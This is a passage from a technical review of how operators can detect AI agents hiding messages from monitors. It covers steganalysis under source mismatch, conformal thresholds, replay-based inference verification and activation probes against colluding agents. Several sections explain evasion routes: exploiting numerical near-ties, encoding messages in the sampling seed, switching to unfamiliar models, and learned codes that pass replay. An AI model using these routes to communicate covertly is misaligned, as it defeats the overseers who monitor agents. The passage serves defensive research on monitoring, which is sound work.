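The measure is 0 when the directions coincide and 1 when they are all at right angles. Hiding messages barely changes these directions, so the rule worked about equally well whether none, half or all of the unlabelled images carried a message. With only ten images, between 24% and 45% of targets had regrets above 5 points, depending on how many of the images carried a message. With 100 images, under 5% of targets did.

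For language models the selector may be unnecessary, since an operator that logs the model and settings behind each message can simply look up the right detector. An outsider has to infer the source from the text, and a short message holds little evidence. In the earlier three-token example, a selector that uses only average surprisal needs about 460 tokens to tell temperature 0.7 from temperature 1 with 5% errors in each direction. (Detecting the Huffman-coded message with the same score takes about 3,700 tokens at temperature 1, so identifying the source is at least the easier problem.)

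The hidden message also biases this selector because it raises average surprisal, as a higher temperature does. Stego objects from agents running at temperature 0.7 would therefore tend to go to the detector for temperature 1. A usable selector would need a text equivalent of the chordal distance used for images, based on features that a hidden message hardly affects.

The pool also has to keep up with new models. Suppose, for illustration, that outside agents can run on models from ten providers, and each provider replaces its model every three months. That adds 40 new sources a year, not counting changes to prompts or temperatures. An operator can't infer from release dates how much accuracy the old detectors lose, because some new models may write much like their predecessors. To find out, the operator could freeze its pool on a given date and measure the regret on every model released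 afterwards.

### One detector for a mixture of sources

The alternative is to train a single detector on many sources, which Mallet and colleagues call the holistic approach. Early versions relied on very large training sets. Pasquet and colleagues rebuilt one and trained it on about seven million images, and it reached 93% on their TwitPic pictures. Their own classifier, which discards unhelpful statistics, reached 95% with as few as 50,000 images.

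Lubenko (2013) writes in *Towards Robust Steganalysis* that the penalty for mismatch may combine an estimation error, which comes from having too few examples, and an adaptation error, which depends on the classifier and on how closely the training and test sources are related. More examples from the training sources can reduce only the estimation error. By this reasoning, another million texts from model A would do little to improve a detector that has to work on model B.

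So it matters which sources go into the mixture. In *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2022) treated this choice as a set covering problem, a standard problem in computer science. They processed photographs from one camera model in 243 ways, trained a detector on each version, tested every detector on every version and recorded the regrets. They then set a maximum acceptable regret. One version "covers" another if a detector trained on the first stays within that limit when tested on the second. Their algorithm picks the version that covers the most others, removes it and everything it covers, and repeats until no versions remain.

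| Largest regret allowed | Training sources needed to cover all 243 |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 26 |
| 4 points | 14 |
| 6 points | 11 |
| 8 points | 10 |
| 10 points | 5 |

At the 10-point limit, two of the five sources covered 94% of the versions between them.

Next, they fine-tuned a neural network on mixtures of the selected sources, leaving out any that covered fewer than ten others, and tested it on Flickr images with unknown processing. The selection made for the 8-point limit gave a regret of 10 points with 11,000 training images. The same number of versions picked at random gave 17 points, and a mixture of all 243 versions gave 18 points with 64,000 images. This is good evidence that choosing sources carefully can work better than using more sources and images, but the benefit was inconsistent. Selections for other limits had regrets of 13 to 18 points on Flickr. On a collection of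 mostly less noisy photographs, the 8-point selection did worse than the random ones, with a regret of 13 points compared with 7. A matched detector had an error of 24% on the Flickr images, so even the best selection left an error of about 34%.

Set covering is related to *robust optimization*, which chooses a detector for its worst source instead of its average one. Abecidan and colleagues take their description of sources from a 2022 paper by Šepák, Adam and Pevný that formulates mismatch in this way. One version of the goal is

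$$\min_\theta\ \max_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\ \big(\varepsilon_s(\theta)-\varepsilon_s^{*}\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the detector's parameters, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of sources, $\varepsilon_s(\theta)$ for the detector's error on source $s$, and $\varepsilon_s^{*}$ for the error of a matched detector. The subtraction prevents one hopeless source from dominating. Say matched detectors have errors of 5% on an easy source and 40% on a hard one. Detector 1 has errors of 20% and 41%, and detector 2 has errors of 7% and 44%. Judged by its worst error, detector 1 wins, 41% to 44%, although it throws away most of what is achievable on the easy source. Judged by its worst regret, detector 2 wins, 4 points to 15.

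To use either technique on language models, an operator would list the models, prompts and sampling settings it expects, and generate covers and stego objects from each. The text results described earlier are somewhat encouraging, since Tang and colleagues' detector handled two very different generators after training on both. But the worst case in the formula is only the worst among the listed sources, so it gives no guarantee for a model that isn't on the list.

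### Why broad training ranks first and can still lose

Mallet and colleagues pooled relative regrets from eight papers on remedies. Broad training had the lowest regret, followed by per-source detectors and adaptation to the new source. But they report that broad training does worse than per-source detectors on a fixed set of sources.

The two findings describe different situations. On a fixed set, the pool always contains the right detector, and the only risk is that the selector misses it. On an unfamiliar source there is no right detector to find. Take per-source detectors with an error of 10% on their own source and 35% on any other, and a broad detector with 14% on sources it trained on and 28% on new ones (invented figures). If the selector is right with probability $q$, the error on the fixed set is

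$$0.10\,q+0.35\,(1-q)$$

which is below 14% as long as $q$ exceeds 84%. On a new source, the per-source detectors have an error of 35% however good the selector is, and the broad detector wins.

The pooled ranking is also a rough comparison, because the eight papers used different images, hiding methods and tests. Some reported lower errors with mismatch than without it, so some of the regrets for broad training and adaptation were negative.

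*Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2024) compared the remedies on the same images, using a simple classifier throughout. Five of the eight targets came from the researchers' own combinations of denoising and sharpening, and the other three consisted of photographs by individual Flickr users, processed in unknown ways. The analyst had up to 500 unlabelled images from each target, all of them covers in the results reported here.

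| Accuracy on the target | Five artificial targets (average) | Sony user | Nikon user | Canon user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched detector | 84% | 92% | 79% | 81% |
| No remedy except matching the JPEG settings | 67% | 54% | 64% | 50% |
| Mixture of eight sources | 69% | 61% | 70% | 52% |
| Selector choosing a detector for each image | 65% | 56% | 75% | 50% |
| Nearest source by chordal distance | 70% | 57% | 75% | 51% |
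| Subspace alignment | 69% | 66% | 51% | 51% |
| Covariance alignment | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Learned processing (TADA) | 73% | 74% | 62% | 56% |

Here the mixture and the nearest-source rule perform about equally, and both fall far short of a matched detector. Choosing the source by chordal distance kept regret under 5 points for 98% of targets when the pool held close relatives of each target. The same rule left a regret of 35 points for the Sony user, whose processing apparently didn't resemble anything in the pool. Having a source in the pool that is close to the new one seems to matter more than which of the two strategies an operator picks.

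### Adapting to unlabelled material

*Domain adaptation* uses unlabelled objects from the new source to adjust the detector or its training data. The simplest form is centring, which subtracts each source's average statistics so that every source has the same average. In tests on Flickr images, *A mishmash of methods for mitigating the model mismatch mess* (Ker and Pevný, 2014) found that centring and combining several classifiers considerably reduced the loss of accuracy from mismatch but did not eliminate it.

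Centring can also erase the evidence. Suppose an agent hides something in every message, so that the feature in the earlier example occurs at the stego rate of 0.51 rather than the cover rate of 0.50. If the operator centres each agent's messages on that agent's own average, this removes the extra 0.01. The average should therefore come from many agents that share a source.

More elaborate methods did not reliably do better in the 2024 comparison. Covariance alignment, which rescales the training statistics so that their covariance matches the target's, reduced the detector to chance accuracy on all eight targets. Subspace alignment, which rotates the main directions of one set onto those of the other, helped on some targets but made the detector useless on the Nikon images, even though the researchers had tuned one of its settings for the best accuracy on the target.

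Their own method, TADA, changes the training images instead. It learns a small filter that makes neighbouring noise values in raw photographs vary together as they do in the target. The analyst applies the filter to 1,000 fresh photographs, hides messages in copies of them, and trains a new detector on the result. This gave the best accuracy for both the Sony and Canon users, though only 56% for Canon. Because the method relies on properties that messages hardly disturb, it still reached 70% on Sony when all the unlabelled images carried a message.

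A version of TADA for language models might take a model the operator can run and adjust its temperature, truncation and prompt until its output resembles the unknown traffic. The adjusted model could then generate labelled training texts. This approach is extrapolated from work on images. It would work best if the operator's model had the same weights as the unknown agents. It is not known how well it would work with a model that is only similar.

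Adapting detectors to new text has had mixed results so far. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, the two baseline detectors still made many errors on a new collection of text after adapting to unlabelled text from it. Labelled examples helped more. Zhang and colleagues' classifier worked fairly well in new settings after seeing one to five examples of each class. But a monitor can only have labelled examples of an agent's coded messages if it has already caught that agent once.

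Methods that match distributions without labels also risk matching them the wrong way round. A similar reversal happens on real images. In the 2022 experiments, Abecidan and colleagues found that a detector trained on images without denoising had an error of 77% on heavily denoised ones, compared with 0.2% for a detector trained on images denoised the same way. Reversing all the first detector's verdicts would have made it more accurate, but unlabelled images alone would not have revealed this.

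### Hiding more messages in the test material

*Unsupervised Steganalysis Based on Artificial Training Sets* (Lerch-Hostalot and Megías, 2016) describes a method that avoids training on another source. The analyst must know the hiding method and roughly how dense the messages are. The analyst hides a random message in every image of the suspect set, A, to get set B, then hides another in every image of B to get set C. A classifier learns to separate A from C and then sorts the images in B. An image sorted with A probably carries one message, so its original had none, while an image sorted with C probably carries two, so its original already had one.

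The tests used sets of 125 covers and 125 stego objects, with the HUGO hiding method at its denser setting. A conventional detector trained on the BOSS collection was 78% accurate on BOSS but only 48% to 51% accurate on six other collections. Re-embedding was 87% accurate on BOSS and between 63% and 100% accurate on the others.

The method produces many false positives when few images carry a message. When five of 125 images did, it found all five but also flagged 57 of the 120 innocent ones. When none did, it flagged 92 of the 125, because it still split them into two groups. Accuracy stayed above 70% only when roughly 10% to 95% of the images carried a message. Ten hidden messages among 100,000 innocent ones is effectively none for this method, so an operator that applied it to all traffic could expect it to flag a large share of messages.

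Text poses a further difficulty because a second message may replace the first instead of adding to it. If a sender encodes bits by choosing between "big" and "large", hiding a new message in the same words overwrites the old choices. Text embedded twice then looks like text embedded once, so B and C can't be told apart. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías warn of the same problem for an image method that overwrites the last bit of nearly every pixel. Codes that hide a message while the model generates its text require a new text for each new message. Re-embedding therefore looks feasible mainly for codes that edit a small part of a finished text.

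### Comparing senders with one another

A monitor that sees many senders can look for the one that differs from the rest. Mallet and colleagues describe several such methods for images, including clustering and nearest-neighbour comparisons. Their pooled results group these methods with other lesser-used remedies, and that group had the worst and most variable relative regrets. They also point out that knowing each sender's source helps the analyst compare senders, but that this is hardly possible with photographs.

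An operator that hosts agents does know, and may have hundreds running on the same model. If it upgrades them all at once, their texts change together. Using the same feature as before, innocent agents might move from a rate of 0.50 to 0.52 and a covert sender from 0.51 to 0.53. A fixed threshold would fail, but the sender would still differ from its peers by 0.01. (This assumes that a hidden message has the same effect in both models.)

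Comparing an agent with its peers is unreliable if the agents have different prompts or if the upgrade reaches only some of them, because an innocent agent can then differ most from the rest. The comparison also needs a reasonable number of peers. Denamganaï's market has three sellers, so each could be compared with only two others, one of which might be its accomplice. A rule that always flags the most unusual sender would flag one even when all of them are innocent, so this kind of monitor still needs a calibrated threshold.

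### Declining to give a verdict

Ker and Pevný also considered detectors with a third possible output, "don't know". To use it well, the analyst needs some way to tell, without labels, that the detector is failing.

*Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (Lerch-Hostalot and Megías, 2019) gets such a sign from contradictions between two detectors. The first separates covers, which contain no message, from images with one message, and the second separates images with one message from images with two. The analyst hides an additional message in each test image and runs both detectors on the original and the new version. If the first detector classifies the original as a cover, for example, the second should find only one message in the new version. The second detector should never find two messages in the original, and the first should never classify the new version as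 a cover. The method labels an image inconsistent if the results break any such rule.

They estimate the error as half the share of inconsistent images. They reason that a detector with an error of 20% is probably guessing on 40% of the images and getting half of those right by luck, and that these guesses produce the contradictions. The table shows results for a detector trained on the BOSS collection and tested on equal numbers of covers and stego objects.

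| Test collection | True error | Predicted error | Consistent images out of 1,000 | Error on consistent images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSS | 24% | 24% | 518 | 16% |
| BOWS2 | 45% | 44% | 127 | 71% |
| ALASKA | 48% | 48% | 50 | 26% |

These checks work very well as a warning about a whole collection, but they are much less useful for deciding which individual verdicts to trust. On BOWS2, the 127 images that passed every check had a higher error than the rest, mostly because they included 89 covers that the detector had wrongly flagged. An operator who sees many contradictions should therefore distrust all the verdicts for that source, including the consistent ones.

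The warning also appeared when the set contained only covers. The predicted error on BOWS2 was then 40%, while the true error was 89%. The formula can't give a value above 50%, but 40% is high enough to show that the detector is unreliable.

A wrong guess about message density does more damage. When the researchers trained on messages 50% denser than those in the test images, the check underestimated the error, predicting 18% when the true figure was 28%. When they trained at half the true density, it overestimated the error, predicting 42% instead of 29%.

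The check relies on re-embedding, so it has the same difficulties with text. An operator of language models can more simply withhold verdicts whenever logs or fixed test prompts indicate a new source. But if messages without a verdict pass unexamined, a covert sender has a reason to use unfamiliar models. A withheld verdict should therefore lead to another check, such as re-running the model that wrote the message.

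### Setting the threshold with honest examples

An operator can reset a detector's threshold using only innocent text. *Split conformal prediction* does this with a guarantee that holds however poor the detector is. The operator leaves the detector unchanged and collects $n$ honest texts that played no part in training it. It sorts their scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)}\le\dots\le s_{(n)}$, and for a false-alarm limit $\alpha$ sets the threshold at

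$$\tau=s_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. It flags a new text if the score exceeds $\tau$.

If the new text is innocent and comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. The detector flags the text only if its score ranks above place $k$, which happens with probability at most $(n+1-k)/(n+1) \le \alpha$.

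For a limit of 1%, the formula needs at least 99 honest texts. With 99, $k=\lceil 100\times0.99\rceil=99$, so the threshold is the highest of the 99 scores, and a new honest text has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring above it. With 98, $k=\lceil 99\times0.99\rceil=99$, but there is no 99th score, so the operator could keep the guarantee only by flagging nothing. In general, $n$ must be at least $1/\alpha-1$.

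| False-alarm limit | Honest texts needed | Expected false alarms among 100,000 innocent messages, at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 10 |

Using the minimum of 99 calibration texts is risky because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low for every later message. With a 1% limit and 99 texts, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 2% is $0.98^{99}$, or about 14%. With 999 texts, it is about 0.5%.

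A change of source breaks the assumption that every place in the ranking is equally likely. That assumption requires *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the texts would not change their joint probability. Suppose innocent scores from model A follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold allows 1% false alarms. If model B raises every score by 1, the false alarm rate rises to 9%. If B lowers every score by 1, the rate falls to 0.04%, and recall will usually fall as well. In tests, Mohsin and Rahman's probe failed in the same way, raising more false alarms when the agents' task changed.

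Exchangeability can fail even when the source model stays the same. Ninety-nine messages from one conversation share a topic and a prompt, so they aren't equivalent to 99 messages from different conversations. Taking one message from each of 99 conversations would be safer.

The calibration texts must also be free of hidden messages, and unlabelled traffic may not be. With 99 texts and a 1% limit on false alarms, a single hidden message that scores above all the other texts becomes the threshold, and the detector then misses every message that scores no higher. With 999 texts, ten hidden messages would have to score above all the others to have the same effect. Freshly generated text from the new model is safer than recorded traffic, provided that the model doesn't already encode something in its ordinary output.

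If the operator knows which source produced each message, it can calibrate a separate threshold for each source, using at least 99 honest texts from each. If it doesn't know, it can calibrate each source separately and apply the highest threshold to all messages. This keeps the false-positive guarantee for every listed source but lowers recall on sources with lower thresholds of their own. A single threshold calibrated on pooled texts would guarantee only the average false-positive rate across sources.

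A monitor can also reuse old calibration texts by weighting each one by how much more probable it is under the new source than under the old one. A monitor that can run both models could compute these weights exactly, but for long texts they become too uneven to be useful. In the three-token example, moving from temperature 1 to 0.7 produces a divergence of about 17 bits over 1,000 tokens, so a typical text from the new setting is around $2^{17}$, or 130,000, times as probable under that setting as under the old one. Almost none of the old texts would resemble it. Generating 999 new texts takes much less computation than weighting enough old ones.

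Conformal calibration limits false alarms but does not guarantee recall. If the new model reverses the order of the scores, so that stego objects tend to score below innocent texts, the recalibrated detector will still flag no more than about 1% of innocent texts, but an even smaller share of stego objects.

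## Checking outputs against a known model and sampler

An operator that hosts an AI agent knows the source model and has its weights. It can also log the prompt, the sampling settings and the seed that determines the random draws. With these, it can rerun the model and check whether each token is the one the model should have picked.

Security researchers developed this check, called *inference verification*, partly to prevent the theft of model weights. An attacker who has broken into the server that runs a model can smuggle out its weights by replacing the code that picks tokens. The new code uses bits of the weights to choose among plausible tokens, and an accomplice recovers those bits from the ordinary-looking answers. The check works equally well on messages between agents, provided that the hidden message is encoded when the server picks the tokens.

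### From a log to a score

The operator logs every prompt and answer along with the seed, the settings and the exact versions of the model and software. A separate, trusted machine then picks some of these records at random and runs each prompt and its answer through the model together. Because the answer already exists, a single pass gives the model's values for every candidate token at every position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts such a pass at three to five times as fast as generating text. The machine judges each token given the preceding text the server actually sent, so one early difference doesn't spoil the later comparisons.

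Next, the trusted machine repeats the random draws. Popular server programs such as vLLM add a random number $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, to the model's value $z_i$ for each token, and pick the token with the highest total:

$$\hat t=\arg\max_i\,(z_i+T g_i)$$

The random numbers follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, which gives each token exactly the probability that the model and temperature imply. Once the seed is known, however, the numbers $g_i$ are fixed and only one token is correct. If the server sent token $t^*$, Karvonen and colleagues score it by how far its total fell short:

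$$\delta=(z_{\hat t}+Tg_{\hat t})-(z_{t^*}+Tg_{t^*})$$

If the three candidates have values 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.2 and −0.3, so the server should have sent the second token. The margin $\delta$ is only 0.1 if it sent the first token instead, which a small rounding difference might explain, but 2.5 if it sent the third, which is much harder to explain innocently.

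### Matching the probabilities is no longer enough

A detector that has only the model's probabilities can't catch Discop or any other perfectly secure method. A monitor that also has the seed can compare the output with what is almost a single innocent text. Tokens chosen to encode an encrypted message don't depend on the seed, so they often differ from that text. With token probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, such a token matches the one the seed would produce only 38% of the time ($0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2$).

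One of Karvonen and colleagues' tests is statistically equivalent to hiding messages, although they hid none. They ran a server with the right model and settings but the wrong seed, so its text followed exactly the right probabilities. The table shows how often the server's tokens matched those of a trusted machine running vLLM on an H200 graphics processor.

| Server | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
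|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, same processor and software | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Honest, older A100 processor | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Honest, Hugging Face software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 100 tokens were enough to detect the wrong seed with an AUROC of 0.9999. Average surprisal was almost the same with either seed, so a detector based on it would not have detected the difference. This is strong evidence that verification can expose a perfectly secure message that uses every token, though a sender who alters only a few tokens is harder to catch.

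### Numerical noise

Even honest servers don't match perfectly. Computers round after each addition, so the final sum depends on the order of the additions. Gond, Kamath and colleagues explain in *LLM-42* (2026) that this order can change with the number of requests a server processes together. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that varying this number alone changed 0.3% to 0.6% of tokens in two Llama models. Changing the processor or software adds further differences. Mixture-of-experts models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, may be especially sensitive because they send each token through a few of many sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones.

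So some cover-source mismatch remains even when the operator knows the source, and its size depends on the model. For the two smaller models, changing the processor or software made little difference. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest server running Hugging Face software had an average margin of 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 of a server whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face runs from their main set of honest examples for this model. They point out that users have to decide which differences to accept.

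Accepting more set-ups as honest makes the check less sensitive. When the trusted machine and the server had the same set-up, the average margin could detect a change of temperature from 1 to 1.1 within a few thousand tokens. After the researchers added A100 runs and other vLLM set-ups to the honest examples, the average margin could no longer detect this change at a 1% false-alarm rate, but average surprisal still could.

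### How much the noise can hide

When two tokens nearly tie, an honest server could send either, so a covert sender can encode information in the choice. An operator can bound the amount sent without knowing the code, because a position where $N$ tokens would pass the check can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the average is at most 0.02 bits per token.

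A rule proposed in 2025 labels a token "dangerous" if it is both unlikely given the seed and outside the model's top few candidates. Its designers tested it on four Llama and Qwen models at temperature 1, with sampling limited to at most 50 candidates and 95% of the probability. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that a sender could convey less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum while the rule flagged fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens, which they describe as slowing a thief down more than 200-fold.

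That factor is generous for covert messages in readable text. The theoretical maximum is about 17 bits per token, which a sender could reach only by choosing freely from the whole vocabulary and writing gibberish. Half a percent of it is about 0.09 bits. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, honest text from the same model had an average surprisal of about 0.4 bits per token, and a sender who matches the model's probabilities can't hide more than that. Compared with such a sender, the reduction is closer to fivefold. (This is a rough comparison between experiments with different prompts, and the 0.09 bits is itself an upper limit.)

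### Adding up evidence over many responses

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token would produce seven false alarms on average in 70,000 honest tokens, which is about 250 responses. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested raising an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. This flagged at least 98% of honest streams of 250 responses on all four of their models. It never caught the simpler of their two hiding methods, because that method's tokens stayed among the model's top candidates. The rule's designers let each operator decide how to combine evidence, so these failures apply to only one way of using the rule.

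Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a different way to combine evidence. They choose a margin and record whether each response contains a mismatch at least that large. From honest responses, they calculate an upper limit $q$ on how often this happens. The evidence starts at 1, and after each response they multiply it by

$$1+\lambda(A-q)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the evidence reacts, and it depends only on earlier responses.

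Suppose $q$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 10/3. A response with a large mismatch then multiplies the evidence by 4, and one without multiplies it by 2/3. If 10% of honest responses contain such a mismatch, the average factor is $0.1\times4+0.9\times\tfrac23=1$, so the expected evidence stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the evidence reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the operator watches. If a sender raises the share of responses with a large mismatch to 40%, the evidence typically grows by over a third per response and passes 200 after about 17 responses.

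The full method averages the evidence for seven margins. Its false-alarm limit of 1% applies to the entire stream, whereas a conformal threshold limits false alarms only per message. Half of the 1% allows for the possibility that the estimates of $q$ are too low.

In the tests, a *seed-blind* sender, who doesn't know the random numbers, hid between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token. The method caught this sender in every stream on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. A *seed-aware* sender can work out which tokens nearly tie and change only those. The table shows results for the densest seed-aware messages tested.

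| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest responses with a mismatch | Hidden bits per token | Streams caught within 250 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 0.030 | 0% |

No honest stream set off an alarm, but this is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams would be, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built all 1,000 streams for each setting by resampling the same 250 responses. The seed-aware sender could hide almost completely when using the two models with the most numerical noise, both of which are mixture-of-experts models. Four models are too few to show that the architecture is responsible.

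Whether 0.03 bits per token matters depends on what the sender wants to send. At that rate, copying the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B would take about 16 trillion tokens. But 250 responses would carry about 2,100 bits, enough for a password or a short set of instructions, and two colluding sellers may need only one bit to agree on a price. A check that stops model theft could therefore still be far too weak to stop agents from coordinating.

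Hiding the seed from the sender helps a great deal, as the seed-blind results show, but the sender must also be unable to choose it. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) describes how a sender can encode a message in the seed without changing the text's statistics. A replay with that seed would match the output, so the operator should draw seeds on a machine that the sender can't influence.

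### Replacing the model

When an operator switches to a new model, it loads the new weights onto the trusted machine and collects a set of honest responses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 250 per model, half to choose the margins and half to estimate how often honest responses exceed them. The operator doesn't need examples of hidden messages, because the check detects departures from the correct token regardless of the hiding method. A text classifier would typically need new labelled examples.

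If an operator replaced Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, recall on the densest seed-aware messages in the table would fall from 100% to zero, even after fresh calibration, because the new model is a harder source. Regret would also be zero, since the check would be correctly matched to the new model.

Like a conformal threshold, the calibration holds only for the mix of prompts, hardware and software used to set it. It also holds only if the server used the known model and sampler to generate the responses the operator collected for calibration.

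### Missing prompts and the cost of checking

A replay needs the exact input, which for an agent includes the system prompt, the results of its tool calls and every message it has received. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using temperature zero, which needs no seed. Two of the companies formatted conversations with an older template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference between their answers and the reference. A monitor that didn't know about the template could have mistaken the difference for tampering.

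Checking a random sample keeps computation low and works well against bulk theft. If 1% of messages carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling works less well when covert messages are rare. In the earlier example, with ten covert messages among 100,000 innocent ones, a 1% sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten. An operator worried about coordination may therefore have to replay everything its most sensitive agents write.

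Removing the numerical noise would make even a single mismatch suspicious. According to Gond and colleagues, processing requests in fixed groups severely slows a server, and software that always adds numbers in the same order has a constant overhead. Their own system checks tokens before releasing them and goes back when it finds a mismatch. These methods work best on uniform hardware, so an operator that uses different types of processors would probably still have to allow for some noise.

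### Agents run by another organisation

Verification by replay requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. The other organisation could send compressed records of the model's activations, but these wouldn't rule out hidden messages, even for an outsider with the weights. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it and send valid records.

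A cryptographic proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the model's weights, but it is slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that a full proof for TinyLlama, a small model, took about 21 minutes with a context of at most eight tokens. Proving a random sample of the steps cut this to under five minutes, but would catch a single false step only about 11% of the time. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes such proofs as infeasible for large models and proposes checks that need less computation, based on methods for keeping a user's data private. For now, an organisation that receives messages from someone else's closed agents mostly has to rely on the text itself or on how its own agents respond.

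### Messages that honest sampling reproduces

Verification shows that a text came from a particular model, prompt and seed, but the text may still carry a covert message, because a model can express one through ordinary sampling. In Denamganaï's market, the first seller's prompt contains the rule about messages that begin with S or L. If the operator replays that seller with its full prompt, it produces the same remark beginning with S, and every token matches apart from numerical noise.

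In that case the operator could find the rule by reading the logged prompt. If the agents learned a code during training, the log would contain no such rule, and a replay with the same weights would still match. Encoded reasoning passes the check for the same reason. Replaying the text with the model as it was before that training would produce many mismatches, but so would any harmless change to the weights.

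## Probes that read a model's internal activations

Replaying an agent can't expose a code it learned in training. But a model that is passing on a secret may process the conversation differently from one that isn't, and an activation probe looks for such differences in the model's activations.

A model's activations may hold evidence of covert messaging that its text lacks, but a probe that reads them is tied to the model it was trained on. The probe's weights refer to that model's activations, whereas a text classifier can run on any model's output, even if it performs poorly.

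### From activations to an alarm

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, which has 5,120 entries in Qwen3-32B. Rose and colleagues read these lists at the last token of an agent's public message, in five layers near the middle of the model. Their framework, HELIOS, trains its probes on simulated committees of four agents. Two of the four have secret instructions to steer the vote, so the researchers know which messages come from colluders.

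They first rescale each entry to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training messages. Logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, then finds a weight for each entry so that the weighted sum separates colluders from honest agents. Scaled to length one, these weights form a *direction* $d$. The score of agent $j$ is

$$s_j=\sum_k z_{jk}\,d_k$$

where $z_{jk}$ is the agent's $k$th rescaled entry. A high score means that the agent's activations resemble a colluder's.

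The monitor doesn't know which agents might be colluding, so it needs a rule for combining their scores. The simplest rule, Peak Suspicion, takes the highest one. Another, Deception Split, assumes that two of the four agents collude. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest, $s_{[1]}$ to $s_{[4]}$, it computes

$$S=\tfrac12\big(s_{[1]}+s_{[2]}\big)-\tfrac12\big(s_{[3]}+s_{[4]}\big)$$

Scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and −0.1 give $S = 1.9 - 0.1 = 1.8$. If all the scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and collusion raises two of them by the same amount, thresholding $S$ is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test that picks the most suspicious pair.

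The subtraction also gives some protection when the source changes. If a new prompt raises all four scores by 1, Peak Suspicion goes from 2.1 to 3.1 and may set off an alarm, but $S$ stays at 1.8. The subtraction doesn't protect against a change that multiplies the scores. Multiplying all four by 1.5, for example, raises $S$ to 2.7.

Rose and colleagues tested three more rules. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the probe's direction. The other two train an additional classifier on the agents' scores or activations. No rule is known to be best for every group size and signal strength, and none performed best in all of their tests.

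### Four models, each with its own probe

NARCBench has three parts. The committees supply the training data. In the Transfer part, agents sabotage other kinds of work, such as a code review, a stock recommendation or a news article. The third part, Stego, is closest to steganography. It consists of 20 blackjack games in which one player tracks the cards and uses table talk to tell a partner how much to bet. Each pair invents its own code. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant the partner should sit out, and an enthusiastic remark about the table's luck meant the partner should bet large.

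The researchers ran the benchmark on four open-weight models and trained a separate probe on each model's committees. For each model, the table compares the best of the five rules with Deception Split alone.

| AUROC | Transfer, best rule | Blackjack, best rule | Transfer, Deception Split | Blackjack, Deception Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
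| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The blackjack result of 0.99 to 1.00, impressive for probes that had never encountered a coded message, depends on choosing the best rule for each model after seeing the test results. On GPT-OSS-20B, Deception Split did worse than guessing, and Activation Alignment reached 0.99. But Activation Alignment had been the worst of the five rules on that model's committees, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 1.00 for the others. An operator who moved to GPT-OSS-20B and chose a rule from the committee results would therefore have rejected Activation Alignment.

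The blackjack codes were harder for text monitors to detect. Qwen3-32B, judging the table talk, flagged one of the 20 games with a code. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 11 when its prompt included examples from the committees, and all 20 with examples of coded card counting, with no false alarms in either case. The text therefore contained enough evidence for a judge to detect the codes when given relevant examples.

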